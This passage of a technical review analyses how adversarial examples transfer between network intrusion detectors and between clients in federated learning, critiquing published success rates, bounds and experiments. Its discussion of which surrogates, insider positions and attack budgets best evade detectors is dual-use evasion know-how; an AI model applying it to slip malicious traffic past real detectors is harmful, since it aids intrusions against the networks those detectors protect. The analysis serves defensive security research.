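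Transfer was surprisingly sensitive to the attack and its step size. On N-BaIoT, JSMA examples made with the smaller step almost always transferred from the 15-layer network to the nine-layer one, but those made with the larger step never did, although they changed the inputs about ten times as much. On DGA, the transfer rate of I-FGSM dropped to 41% at a step of 0.1, although the average change was almost the same as at the smaller steps, and the closely related PGD reached only 32%. Each rate comes from one trained pair of networks, so some of these differences may be specific to that pair. The RIPE Atlas results, all below 2%, deserve little weight because the reported sizes of the changes are identical to those for N-BaIoT or DGA, which looks like a copying error.

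Other studies also report poor transfer between unlike models. Few of Alhussien and colleagues' examples still worked on a deep belief network, a more complex model with stacked layers of a different kind. ZOO, the query-based attack described earlier, fooled a decision tree on 19.5% of flows, but the same examples fooled gradient-boosted trees less than 2% of the time. *Understanding the Ineffectiveness of the Transfer Attack in Intrusion Detection System*, a book chapter, tried several attacks on detectors with different parameters and structures. As its title indicates, it found transfer attacks generally ineffective, but it also reports that they share some properties with white-box attacks, which might help in designing better ones.

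### Fifteen models on the same traffic

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026), the broadest recent comparison, is much less reassuring. It used about 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in one format and covers 20 categories of attack. Eight adversarial methods altered malicious flows to fool a small feed-forward network, and 14 other models then classified the altered flows.

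PGD, FGSM and DeepFool succeeded most consistently, with median success rates of 82% to 88% across the models. HopSkipJump and CW2 succeeded about half the time on average, with more variation between models, and ZOO did worse on average. CW2 is a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which trades the size of the change against the model's confidence in the wrong label. Another version, which limits the largest change to any feature, had one of the two lowest medians. The other was JSMA, which had been the most successful attack on N-BaIoT in 2021.

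The paper gives the average success rate before any defence as 41% in one place and 56% in another. Its detection figures support 56%. The test set contained 230,879 ordinary malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones, and the average model detected 87% of the ordinary flows and 67% of the two groups together. It therefore detected about 292,200 flows, of which about 200,900 were ordinary. The remaining 91,300 are 44.5% of the altered flows, so about 55.5% evaded detection.

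The same calculation gives approximate success rates for individual models:

| Model | Altered flows that evaded it |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (the surrogate) | 82% |
| Random forest | 71% |
| XGBoost | 52% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 32% |
| LightGBM | 25% |

Models with an architecture similar to the surrogate's were not easier to fool here. The multilayer perceptron is the model in the list most similar to the surrogate, but it was harder to fool than the forest, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. LightGBM and XGBoost both build trees in sequence, yet their results differ by a factor of two.

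Some of the successes in this study are not due to transfer. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical classifier, missed 57% of the malicious flows before they were altered and, by the calculation above, about 72% afterwards. Most of the 72% therefore probably reflects a poor detector.

A forest's apparent robustness can be misleading for a related reason. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi call their forest stable because the transferred examples lowered its accuracy to 80.5% and no further, however large the changes. But about 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign, so a forest that labelled every flow benign would have about the same accuracy. The constant figure may therefore mean that the forest missed nearly every altered attack. The detection rate on malicious flows alone would show whether it did.

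### Different training data

When Nowroozi and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the dataset, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time, and most success rates were close to zero. When they changed both the architecture and the dataset, the highest rate was 4%. However, changing the dataset also changed the task. There is little reason for a network trained to recognise suspicious domain names to share weaknesses with one trained on botnet traffic. Two detectors trained on different companies' traffic would have far more in common.

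The follow-up by Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023), *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, is closer to that situation. It used traffic captures from two sources, labelled CIC and UNSW, and converted both to a common format with the same software. One model had nine convolutional layers and the other had three. The attack pushes each example past the surrogate's decision boundary until the example reaches a chosen distance from the boundary or the total change reaches a limit.

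| What differs | Success on target, 2021 | Success on target, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0–100% | 41–100% |
| Training data | 0–20% | 43–100% |
| Both | 0–4% | 53–100% (nine-layer surrogate) |

The extra distance may not have caused this large contrast. The follow-up gives no success rates for the same networks without the extra distance, and its comparison with the earlier study uses different data. I-FGSM also changed the inputs less in the follow-up, by an average of less than 3. In 2021, it changed the N-BaIoT inputs by more than 20 on average, on what appears to be a scale of 0 to 255, with almost no transfer.

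Training the networks on different data also did not visibly reduce transfer. Examples made on the nine-layer network fooled the three-layer one 69% of the time on average when both had trained on the same data, and 78% when the data differed. Perhaps the common format made the two datasets similar as network inputs, or perhaps the networks were fragile in some simple way that depended little on either dataset.

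There are other reasons for caution. Nowroozi and colleagues counted a rate above 40% as successful transfer, while the earlier study required 50%. Their published algorithm also checks the target's label while making the example, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. For the nine-layer networks, the FGSM results from CIC to UNSW are identical to those from UNSW to CIC, including the sizes of the changes.

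Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi took all their models trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them, without retraining, on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With a limit of 0.03 per feature, PGD overturned 8% of the multilayer perceptron's correct labels, compared with 64% on the original data. The random forest's accuracy stayed at 72.0%.

The paper concludes that adversarial examples transfer poorly from one dataset to another, but the detectors transferred poorly too. On the new data, the forest was slightly less accurate than a rule that never raises an alarm, which would be right on the 72.6% of flows that were benign. Logistic regression and a convolutional network misclassified over 90% of the flows before the attack, and the attack made both more accurate. An attack can do little further damage to detectors that already perform this badly. The surrogate and the targets were also trained on the same dataset,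 so the test doesn't show how well adversarial examples transfer to a target trained on different traffic.

### Two proposed protections

Nowroozi and colleagues suggest using a different architecture for the detector. They replaced the target with an LSTM, a recurrent network designed for sequences, and repeated two of the attacks that had transferred. JSMA's success rate fell from 99.6% to 23.6%, and that of L-BFGS fell from 63% to 0.1%. This helps against an attacker who assumes the detector is a convolutional network. However, an attacker can train an LSTM surrogate if they guess the architecture correctly, or use a mixed surrogate such as ETA's if they can't guess it.

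They also suggest continuing to train the target on examples from the attacks that transferred best. On DGA, this reduced the success rates of the other tested attacks to 2% or less. On N-BaIoT, L-BFGS had not transferred to the target at all before, but it succeeded 20.1% of the time after the target was trained further on JSMA examples. (They label these figures test accuracy, but the figures make sense only as attack success rates.) Training against one attack may therefore have made the target vulnerable to another, though a single result is weak evidence of that.

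### What validity constraints change

Alhussien and colleagues applied the usual restrictions on traffic features and preserved correlations estimated by linear regression. They required each altered feature to keep roughly the same mean and standard deviation, so that the flows would not stand out as a group.

These constraints reduced the attacks' success mainly on the surrogate. On UNSW-NB15, DeepFool's success rate there fell from nearly 100% to almost zero, and the Carlini and Wagner attack's fell from 99.3% to 42.2%. On IoT-23, which has fewer features, DeepFool's rate fell from 95% to 34%. The method repairs flows after the attack has altered them, and a repair can undo the change that moved a flow across the decision boundary. Alhussien and colleagues think DeepFool is affected more because it treats the boundary as locally straight, and the repairs disrupt that approximation.

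The constraints had much less effect on transfer. Carlini and Wagner examples transferred to the similar network about as well with constraints as without, and few of either kind worked on the deep belief network. The constraints mainly reduce the number of examples an attacker has that are worth sending.

Suppose that 90% of the examples that fool the surrogate also fool the target, with or without constraints. Without constraints, 99.3% of the flows fooled the surrogate, so about 89% would evade both detectors. With constraints, 42.2% fooled the surrogate, so about 38% would evade both. Only about 76% of the constrained Carlini and Wagner examples passed the study's validity check. If valid examples were as likely to evade detection as invalid ones, about 29% of the flows would be valid and evade both detectors.

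### Why the results disagree

The tests with limits from 0.01 to 0.05 suggest that the size of the changes accounts for part of the disagreement. Even a small limit can allow a large change. If the longest connection in the training data lasted 120 seconds, a change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is six seconds. That barely affects a 100-second download, but it lengthens a 0.1-second probe to 6.1 seconds. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* gives no limit for its attacks, and alters features without checking whether anyone could send the resulting traffic. Large changes to many features at once would help explain why its random forest did so badly. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, required their altered flows to stay valid.

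Shared preprocessing probably matters as much. In the 2026 evaluation, every model was trained on the same flows, with the same features on the same scale. NF-UQ-NIDS includes traffic from several networks, but each model was trained on all of them, so the high success rates apply only to a change of architecture. Sensors at separate sites would also differ in other ways. For example, one site's extractor might close a flow after 60 seconds while another closes it after 120, so a single long connection becomes two flows at the first site and one at the second. An alteration calculated from one site's flow totals might then produce quite different totals at the other.

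The 2021 study is at the opposite extreme because its datasets described different kinds of object. One study found almost no transfer across datasets and the other found a lot, and I think whether the datasets were related explains more of this difference than the follow-up's extra distance. Neither result is a good estimate of transfer between two companies that run similar detectors on their own traffic. To measure that, researchers would have to train the surrogate at one company and the target at the other, then send altered packets past the target.

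### Combining the alarms

An owner of several detectors can also combine their verdicts. Suppose three sensors inspect the same malicious connection, and the attacker's changes to it evade each sensor 60% of the time. Under an any-alarm rule, the system raises an alarm if at least one sensor does, so the connection has to evade all three. Under a majority vote, it has to evade at least two.

If the sensors fail independently, the shares that get through are

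any alarm: 0.6³ = 0.216,

majority: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

If their failures are fully correlated, an alteration that evades one sensor evades them all, and the number of sensors no longer matters.

| | Any-alarm rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Fully correlated failures | 60% | 60% |

The majority vote does worse than a single sensor here because each sensor misses more than half of the altered connections, and voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for the individual sensors. If each sensor missed 40% and the sensors failed independently, the vote would miss 35.2%. In the 2026 evaluation, combinations of nine models missed up to 98% of PGD's examples but only 13% of JSMA's, and a simple majority vote missed 60% over all eight attacks.

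Transfer creates the correlation. The attacker sends the same altered connection past every sensor, and the more often an alteration that evades one sensor also evades the next, the less each extra sensor adds. Suppose 60% of altered connections evade the first sensor, 90% of those also evade the second, and 95% of those that evade both also evade the third. The any-alarm rule then lets through 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 51.3%, instead of the 21.6% expected if each sensor independently missed 60%.

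TIKI-TAKA combined three detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did, so an attack had to evade all three. If the detectors missed attacks independently, multiplying their individual evasion rates for each attack and averaging the results would give a success rate of roughly 2%. The actual rate was 11.0%. Not all of the difference is due to transfer, because the attacker could probe the combined system directly and the detectors already missed some of the same flows when they were unaltered.

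The any-alarm rule also produces more false alarms. If each of three sensors independently flags 1% of benign connections, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. For a million benign connections a day, that means about 29,700 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from one sensor and about 300 from a majority vote of the three. With ten sensors, the any-alarm rate would rise to 9.6%, and analysts would probably start to ignore the alarms.

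Extra sensors add fewer false alarms if the sensors tend to flag the same benign connections. If they flag exactly the same ones, three sensors raise no more false alarms than one. But detectors whose false alarms overlap this much have probably learned similar patterns, in which case an alteration that evades one is also more likely to evade the rest.

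## When the attacker is a client of the federation

An attacker who joins a federation may not need adversarial examples to transfer between models. Under FedAvg, an alteration that evades a hostile client's own copy of the global model will also evade every other member that runs the same version with the same threshold and feature extractor. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes evasion by a client as a white-box attack. An outsider can at best query the finished model or listen in on the federation's communications.

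### What each training method gives an insider

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) compares what a malicious client knows under three training methods. Under FedAvg, it has the target model. Under local training, each client trains alone, so the attacker has only an ordinary surrogate built from its own data. Personalised federated learning falls in between. If clients retrain the global model on local data, the attacker has the model from which every victim started. If clients share base layers and keep their own final layers, the attacker has those shared layers.

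The personalised method that Kim and colleagues tested is FedEM, which Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*. It treats each client's data as a mixture of M underlying distributions. The clients jointly train M component models, h_1 to h_M, and each client k learns its own mixture weights, which add up to 1. Its personalised model is

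h_k(x) = π_k1 · h_1(x) + π_k2 · h_2(x) + … + π_kM · h_M(x).

The server sends all the components to the clients, so an insider has every part of a victim's model except the weights. With three components, the insider is missing only two numbers.

Hiding those numbers may not protect the victim much. Suppose the three components give an altered flow malicious probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.48. Any weighted average of these is between 0.30 and 0.48, so the flow evades every client whose threshold is 0.5. An alteration that fools only some components is less reliable. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, an insider with equal weights gets 0.37, but a victim with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.67 and raises an alarm. An insider would therefore want to fool all the components, although a valid alteration that does so may not exist.

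### Hiding the model from its users

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, object that clients often can't access the model they run. Their example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to train its next-word prediction. Users take part by installing an app, and would have to break into it or intercept and decrypt its communications to extract the model. Li and colleagues therefore study an attacker who has some of the training data but not the model.

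How strong this objection is for intrusion detectors depends on who controls the client. A service provider could lock the model inside a home gateway, much as Google does inside an app, but a hospital that trains a detector on its own servers can normally read the weights. Secure hardware could hide the weights even there, but many devices don't have it, and training a model inside it may be too slow.

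Even if the model is locked, the insider still has a working detector. It can run altered traffic through its own copy and see which flows raise an alarm, without sending anything to the victim. Under FedAvg, the victim runs the same model, so the results apply to the victim's detector too. In the TIKI-TAKA tests, the attack that needed the fewest queries took a few hundred per success, and an insider's queries would appear only in its own logs. To prevent this, the provider would have to monitor or limit what clients run through their own detectors.

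### Attacks among 40 clients

Kim and colleagues measured the insider's advantage on images and text. They divided each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News, unevenly among clients and had every client attack every other. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 40 clients. For CelebA, they sorted photographs of celebrities into 16 classes by combining four yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and wearing glasses. For Fake News, a language model turns each article into numbers, which the classifier uses to label it real or fake. They also ran a version with 50 clients on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

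The attacker ran ten-step PGD on its own model, and the total change to an input was limited to a Euclidean length of 4.5. If the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image range from 0 to 1, that limit allows every value to change by about 0.08, or 21 of 255 brightness levels. Image studies often allow only 8 levels, so this limit was generous.

For comparison, the outsider's surrogate was a separate FedAvg model that started from a different random seed. The table shows the victims' average accuracy without an attack and on inputs altered by each kind of attacker.

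| Data | Training | No attack | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
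| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Local | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | FedEM | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The insider's near-total success against FedAvg is unsurprising, because it already had a copy of the model it attacked. The insider outperformed the outsider by only two percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 25 on Fake News. A real outsider would probably do worse than the one tested, because few could train a surrogate as good as the federation's own model.

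Local training appears most resistant on CIFAR-10 mostly because its models were poor to begin with. A model that is right 38% of the time has little accuracy to lose, and the attacker's model, which is just as poor, does not reliably show what would fool another. The attack did more damage where clients trained better models alone. On Fake News, local accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.23, well below random guessing between two labels. On CIFAR-100, local training was nearly as accurate as FedAvg before the attack and fell from 0.29 to 0.04, so keeping the models separate gave almost no protection.

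FedEM did better than FedAvg against insiders on every dataset, and on CelebA and Fake News it was also more accurate without an attack. But its accuracy against them on CIFAR-10 was 0.13, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. The result may also overstate FedEM's robustness, because each insider attacked its own mixture of the components rather than trying to fool all of them. When Kim and colleagues let up to three clients with different kinds of data combine their alterations, the attack on FedEM became more successful. A single insider who receives all the components could perhaps do much the same alone.

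None of these figures is a transfer rate. Kim and colleagues measured baseline accuracy on the victim's data, but the altered inputs came from the attacker's data. A model trained only on the victim's data might have misclassified some of those inputs even without the alterations. The figures also include inputs that did not fool the attacker's own model.

Three more experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that similar models share weaknesses. FedEM became less resistant when the clients' data were more alike. Extra training on local data made both FedAvg and FedEM clients more resistant, although FedAvg's accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted. Attacks with more steps did more damage under FedAvg and FedEM but made little difference under local training.

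### How far apart the clients' models were

On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between clients' decision boundaries and the disagreement between their gradients. A value of zero on either measure means the models are identical in that respect.

| Training | Boundary gap, adversarial direction | Gradient disagreement | Accuracy under insider attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
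| FedEM | 4.48 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Local | 24.0 | 1.31 | 0.33 |

Under local training, the average gap between the attacker's and victim's boundaries was more than five times the attack's budget of 4.5, so pushing an example slightly past the attacker's boundary would rarely have carried it past the victim's too. Under FedEM, the average gap was about equal to the budget. Its standard deviation was 4.81, larger than the average, which suggests that many gaps were small and a few were very large. An insider may therefore find some members much easier to fool than others.

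This is weak evidence that the distances explain the attack's success. FedAvg's distances are zero by definition, so only two methods are left to compare, and those two also differed greatly in accuracy.

### What averaging does to the target

If the system hides the global model from its clients, a malicious client might still train a detector on its own data. Averaging can make that detector a better surrogate for the global model than for another client's separately trained model. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data each train one of the linear detectors from the earlier example, with weights (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). FedAvg averages these to (4, 2.33).

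The first client is the insider. The cosine between its weights and the average is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 2.33) / (5 × 4.63) = 0.92,

compared with 0.60 for the third client's own weights. If a malicious flow scores 2 on all three detectors, it also scores 2 on the average. A step along the insider's gradient evades the global model once it is longer than 0.47, but has to exceed 0.67 to evade the third client's own detector.

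This is partly because the average includes the insider's own weights. Leaving them out gives (4.5, 1.5), which still has a cosine of 0.82 with the insider's weights, because averaging the other two clients cancels some of their differences. In a large federation, the insider's contribution would be negligible and only the effect of this cancellation would remain. The second client's own weights are even closer to the insider's than the full average is, with a cosine of 0.96, so that client would be slightly easier to fool if it used its own model.

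An attacker can use the same numbers to choose a surrogate against a personalised victim. In one method that Marfoq and colleagues discuss, each client mixes the global model with a local one. If the third client mixes them equally, its personalised model has weights (4.5, 1.17).

| Insider's surrogate | Cosine with the personalised victim |
|---|---|
| Its own local model, (3, 4) | 0.78 |
| Its own personalised model, (3.5, 3.17) | 0.89 |
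| The global model, (4, 2.33) | 0.96 |

The global model is the best of these surrogates because it lacks the peculiarities of the insider's detector. An insider that can read the global model would therefore do better to craft adversarial examples against it than against its own detector. Averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same as averaging their outputs, so the effect may be weaker or less regular than in this example.

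### A bound based on the clients' data

In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) try to derive transfer from the clients' data. They study FedProx and assume that clients use their models after local training, so each client's model may differ. The attacker is a current or former client that knows only the task, its own data and its own model.

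They measure transferability by the difference between the attacker's and the victim's loss on an adversarial example x′,

gap = | L_A(x′) − L_V(x′) |,

and treat a smaller gap as stronger transfer. The proof begins by assuming that the loss can't change faster than a constant ι times the distance between two sets of weights. If the attacker's and victim's weights are close, their losses must then be close too.

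Both clients start the round from the same global model, so the distance between them is initially zero. Each local training step can then increase it:

new distance ≤ b · old distance + η · G · D, with b = 1 − ημ + ηγ.

Here η is the learning rate, μ the strength of the FedProx penalty for moving away from the global model, γ a limit on how quickly the loss gradient changes with the weights, and G the largest gradient on the attacker's model. D is the difference between the two clients' label distributions. Repeating this for m steps gives

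gap ≤ ι · η · D · (G_(m−1) + b · G_(m−2) + … + b^(m−1) · G_0),

where each G is the largest gradient at that step. On this account, clients with the same mix of labels stay close together, and an example made on one should work on the other.

### Errors in the printed theorem

The printed theorem differs from this in two ways. It adds the label difference to the sum of gradients, where the proof multiplies them. It also sums the differences between the label distributions without taking absolute values, so that sum is always zero.

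Suppose 70% of the attacker's flows are benign and 30% are scans, while the victim has 70% benign flows, 10% scans and 20% backdoor traffic. The signed differences are 0, −0.2 and +0.2. They add up to zero, as they must for any two distributions, because each distribution adds up to 1. With the plus sign, the printed bound would therefore contain no comparison of the clients' data. With the multiplication, the bound would be zero, which would mean that any two clients had identical losses.

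Xiong and colleagues almost certainly meant absolute values. Absolute values give D = 0.4 in the example, and the experiments use them to measure the difference between clients. The derivation also leads to absolute values if each class keeps a separate gradient, because the classes' contributions then can't simply cancel.

### What the corrected bound leaves out

Even when corrected, the bound compares only how often each label occurs. The proof uses the same gradient function for both clients, which assumes that traffic with a given label looks the same on both networks. With a two-label detector, one client's malicious traffic could be all scans and another's all backdoors. If the malicious share is the same for both, D = 0, and the bound implies that local training leaves their models identical even though they learned from different attacks. Labelling traffic by type of attack would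 help, but a flooding attack at a hospital may still look different from one at a factory.

A bound on the loss gap also differs from a transfer rate. If the attacker's detector gives an altered flow a malicious probability of 0.10, its loss is 2.30. With a gap of at most 1, the victim's loss is at least 1.30, so its malicious probability is at most 0.27 and the flow evades detection. With a bound of 2, the victim's probability could be as high as 0.74, so the flow may or may not evade detection. A small bound can therefore guarantee that an attack transfers, but a large bound doesn't mean that it fails. The actual gap can also be large because the victim's loss is higher than the attacker's, which means the example works even better against the victim's detector.

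The bound grows quickly with local training. With D = 0.4, a learning rate of 0.01, μ = 0.1, γ = 10, and ι and every G set to 1, it is about 0.06 after ten steps but over 500 after 100 steps. A limit of 500 on a loss gap is not useful, since even a badly wrong prediction usually has a loss of only a few units. A stronger FedProx penalty lowers b and slows the growth. If the theorem is a reasonable guide, the penalty that helps clients with different data train together should also make it easier for one of them to fool the others.

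The proof covers fewer attackers than the paper describes. It subtracts one client's weights from another's, which requires the two models to have the same architecture, but Xiong and colleagues say the attack can work whatever the structure of the victim's model. The proof also doesn't cover a former client, because its model didn't start from the current round's global model. Including it would require an extra term, b^m times the distance between the two starting points.

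### Xiong and colleagues' experiments

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients and two kinds of convolutional network. The attacker ran four gradient-based attacks on its own model, each taking 100 steps and changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the two models' weights increased. The loss gap tended to rise with the difference in label distributions, with Spearman correlations of just over 0.4 and 0.5 for the two datasets. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and a value of 1 would mean that a larger difference in labels always came with a larger gap.) These correlations are moderate, so much of the variation in the gap must have had other causes.

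The differences in labels did little to protect undefended clients. With FedProx and no special defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every test, whether the data were IID or non-IID. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, one of the networks was 94.49% accurate with IID data and 87.01% with non-IID data. Xiong and colleagues say the attacks tended to be slightly less effective when the data were non-IID, but this can't be checked when accuracy is given as "below 1%" in both cases.

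These near-total successes are hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in success at larger distances, unless that comparison included pairs of models much farther apart than those in the accuracy tests. FedProx's penalty may have kept most clients so close to the global model that their differences didn't matter. FedEM, which lets each client weight its components differently, left its clients somewhat less exposed in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. But those experiments used different networks and a different attack budget, so the methods can't be fairly compared from these two sets of results.

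## When the attacker holds only some clients' data

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) studies attackers who have only data, unlike the insiders in the previous section, who had a model to work on. A group of clients joins the federation, trains honestly and sends the server ordinary updates, but cannot read the global model. After training, the group pools its data, trains a surrogate model on it and uses the surrogate to craft adversarial examples. Defences against poisoning look for suspicious updates, which these clients never send. The preprint dates from October 2023, and Li and colleagues published a reviewed version under a slightly longer title in November 2024.

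All the tests used images. In the main setup, the researchers split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random among 100 clients, so each had 500 images and roughly the same mix of the ten classes. The models were a deep image network (ResNet50) and a much smaller convolutional network. The attack was ten-step PGD, which could change each colour value by at most 8/255. Because a model's accuracy affects how well adversarial examples transfer, they stopped training each ResNet50 at 90% accuracy and each small network at 75%.

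Li and colleagues define the transfer rate the same way as this reference, so their figures are easier to interpret than most in the previous two sections.

### Transfer by training method

They first compared surrogates and targets trained in the federation with ones trained centrally.

| Surrogate | Target | Transfer rate, ResNet50 | Transfer rate, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | Federated | 99.8% | 76.3% |
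| Federated | Centralised | 97.7% | 71.8% |
| Centralised | Federated | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| Centralised | Centralised | 91.5% | 68.2% |

The federated target was harder to fool than the centralised target only when the surrogate was centralised. It was slightly easier to fool when the surrogate was federated.

Examples made with a federated surrogate fooled both targets more often than examples made with a centralised one, by 28 percentage points for the federated ResNet50 and by 6 for the centralised ResNet50. Li and colleagues conclude that examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. That is true when the surrogate is fixed and the target changes, but not when the target is fixed as the centralised ResNet50 and the surrogate changes.

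One possible reason is that averaging removes some of each client's peculiarities and leaves a more stable surrogate, which would fit the finding by Demontis and colleagues that stable surrogates transfer better. The experiment can't confirm this because the two kinds of model also differed in their optimiser settings (the centralised ones used momentum and a lower learning rate).

The paper also describes federated models as more robust to white-box attacks at equal accuracy. For the ordinary ResNet50, accuracy under attack was 0.05% with federated training and 0.01% with central training, a difference of about four images in the 10,000-image test set. The gap was larger for the small networks, at 3.7% against 1.2%. Adversarial training widened the ResNet50 gap to 36.4% against 23.3% when the researchers stopped training both models at about 80% accuracy on unaltered images. When they trained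 both for longer, the centralised model reached 46.1% under attack, against 39.1% for the federated one, and was also more accurate on unaltered images.

### How many clients the attacker needs

A group of malicious clients would normally have much less than the full training set. The next table gives the transfer rate from a centrally trained ResNet50 surrogate to the federated target, according to how many of the 100 clients supplied the surrogate's training data.

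| Clients held | Images | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 71.9% |

(An appendix gives 68.9% for the last row.) The attack was most successful when the attacker had about a fifth of the data, and became less successful as the attacker gained more data. The small network had no such peak in these figures, with about 50% using data from 20 clients and 56.6% using data from all 100.

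Li and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. With little data, the surrogate is inaccurate and its decision boundary is far from the target's. More data fixes that but leaves the difference between central and federated training. To test this explanation, they trained the surrogate as a small federation, keeping the malicious clients' data in separate parts. The transfer rate was then slightly higher with few clients, and it kept rising to 99% as the number of clients increased.

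This supports their explanation, although the stopping rule may contribute as well. A central surrogate with all the data probably reaches 90% accuracy in fewer passes than one with 10,000 images, so the two also differ in how long they trained. The 99% figure comes from the end of the range where the surrogate had the most data, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with two or three clients.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the federation divided its data. In four repetitions, surrogates trained on the same division as the target did about as well as surrogates trained on a different one (p = 0.393). Four repetitions are too few to rule out a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

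Standard training techniques helped most when the attacker had data from the fewest clients. The researchers started the surrogate from weights trained on ImageNet and added altered copies of its training images. The transfer rate rose from around 3% to 36% with one client's data and 48% with two, and it exceeded 80% with seven to ten. Stronger attacks also raised the transfer rate. AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, passed 80% with three clients' data and reached 85% with ten. An attack that exploits the skip connections in ResNets needed data from ten clients to pass 80%.

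An attacker with an old copy of the global model, such as a former client that could once read it, would do about as well as 20 clients pooling their data. The target trained for about 75 epochs, and adversarial examples made on copies saved at epochs 20, 40 and 60 transferred to it 90.0%, 91.5% and 94.7% of the time. Small differences between these figures mean little, because the same comparison lists only 91.5% for a white-box attack on the finished model, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.05% accuracy under white-box attack reported earlier in the paper.

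### Queries or data

An outsider could instead send queries to the target and train a surrogate on its answers. In a 100-client federation, matching one client's data takes 500 queries, and matching 20 clients' data takes 10,000. For the same amount of data, the query-trained surrogate did slightly better than the malicious clients' central surrogate, but their federated surrogate beat the query-trained one at every size tested.

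The slight advantage of queries makes sense because the answers reveal the target's decision boundary, including its mistakes. Malicious clients, however, get their labels without querying the target and leave no trace of probing. An attacker could also combine the two, training the surrogate mostly on the clients' data and correcting it with a few queries. Li and colleagues expect this to work better than either method alone but did not test it.

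A surrogate trained on the clients' images did better than one trained on unseen images from the same distribution, and a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, was ineffective. Li and colleagues call the federation's actual training data crucial. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Demontis and colleagues obtained good transfer with surrogates and targets trained on separate samples from the same source. Belonging to the federation probably helps an attacker most when there is no other way to get data from that source, as is likely with traffic inside hospitals or factories.

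### More clients, uneven data and wider averaging

The remaining experiments changed the federation and kept the surrogate centralised. For each change, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the quantity they varied and the transfer rate. A negative value means transfer tended to fall as the quantity rose. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real association.

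| Quantity increased | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the federation | −0.63 (0.003) | −0.83 (<0.001) |
| Evenness of class mix across clients (Dirichlet α) | 0.59 (0.006) | 0.07 (0.76) |
| Maximum classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 (<0.001) | 0.45 (0.009) |
| Maximum classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 (<0.001) | 0.67 (0.005) |
| Inequality in the amount of data per client | −0.44 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.84) |
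| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with all the data | −0.79 (<0.001) | −0.83 (<0.001) |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 (<0.001) | −0.77 (<0.001) |

The Dirichlet parameter α controls how evenly the researchers divide each class among the clients. A large α gives all the clients similar mixtures, while a small α might give one client most of the pictures of frogs and another most of the trucks.

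The evidence is strongest for averaging, where all four correlations are large. It is weaker for uneven data. Limiting the number of classes per client reduced transfer for both networks, but the other two measures of unevenness had no detectable effect on the small network. Li and colleagues also used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Their p-values for the number of clients differ between the main text (0.03 and 0.01) and the appendix, though all are below that threshold.

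Correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. The limited-data attacks give some idea of the size and suggest that the number of clients matters less than the table implies. Two malicious clients out of ten, five out of 30 and 20 out of 100 each achieved a transfer rate of about 90%. These groups held 17% to 20% of the data, so a federation of 100 clients was no better protected than one of ten against attackers with a similar share of the data.

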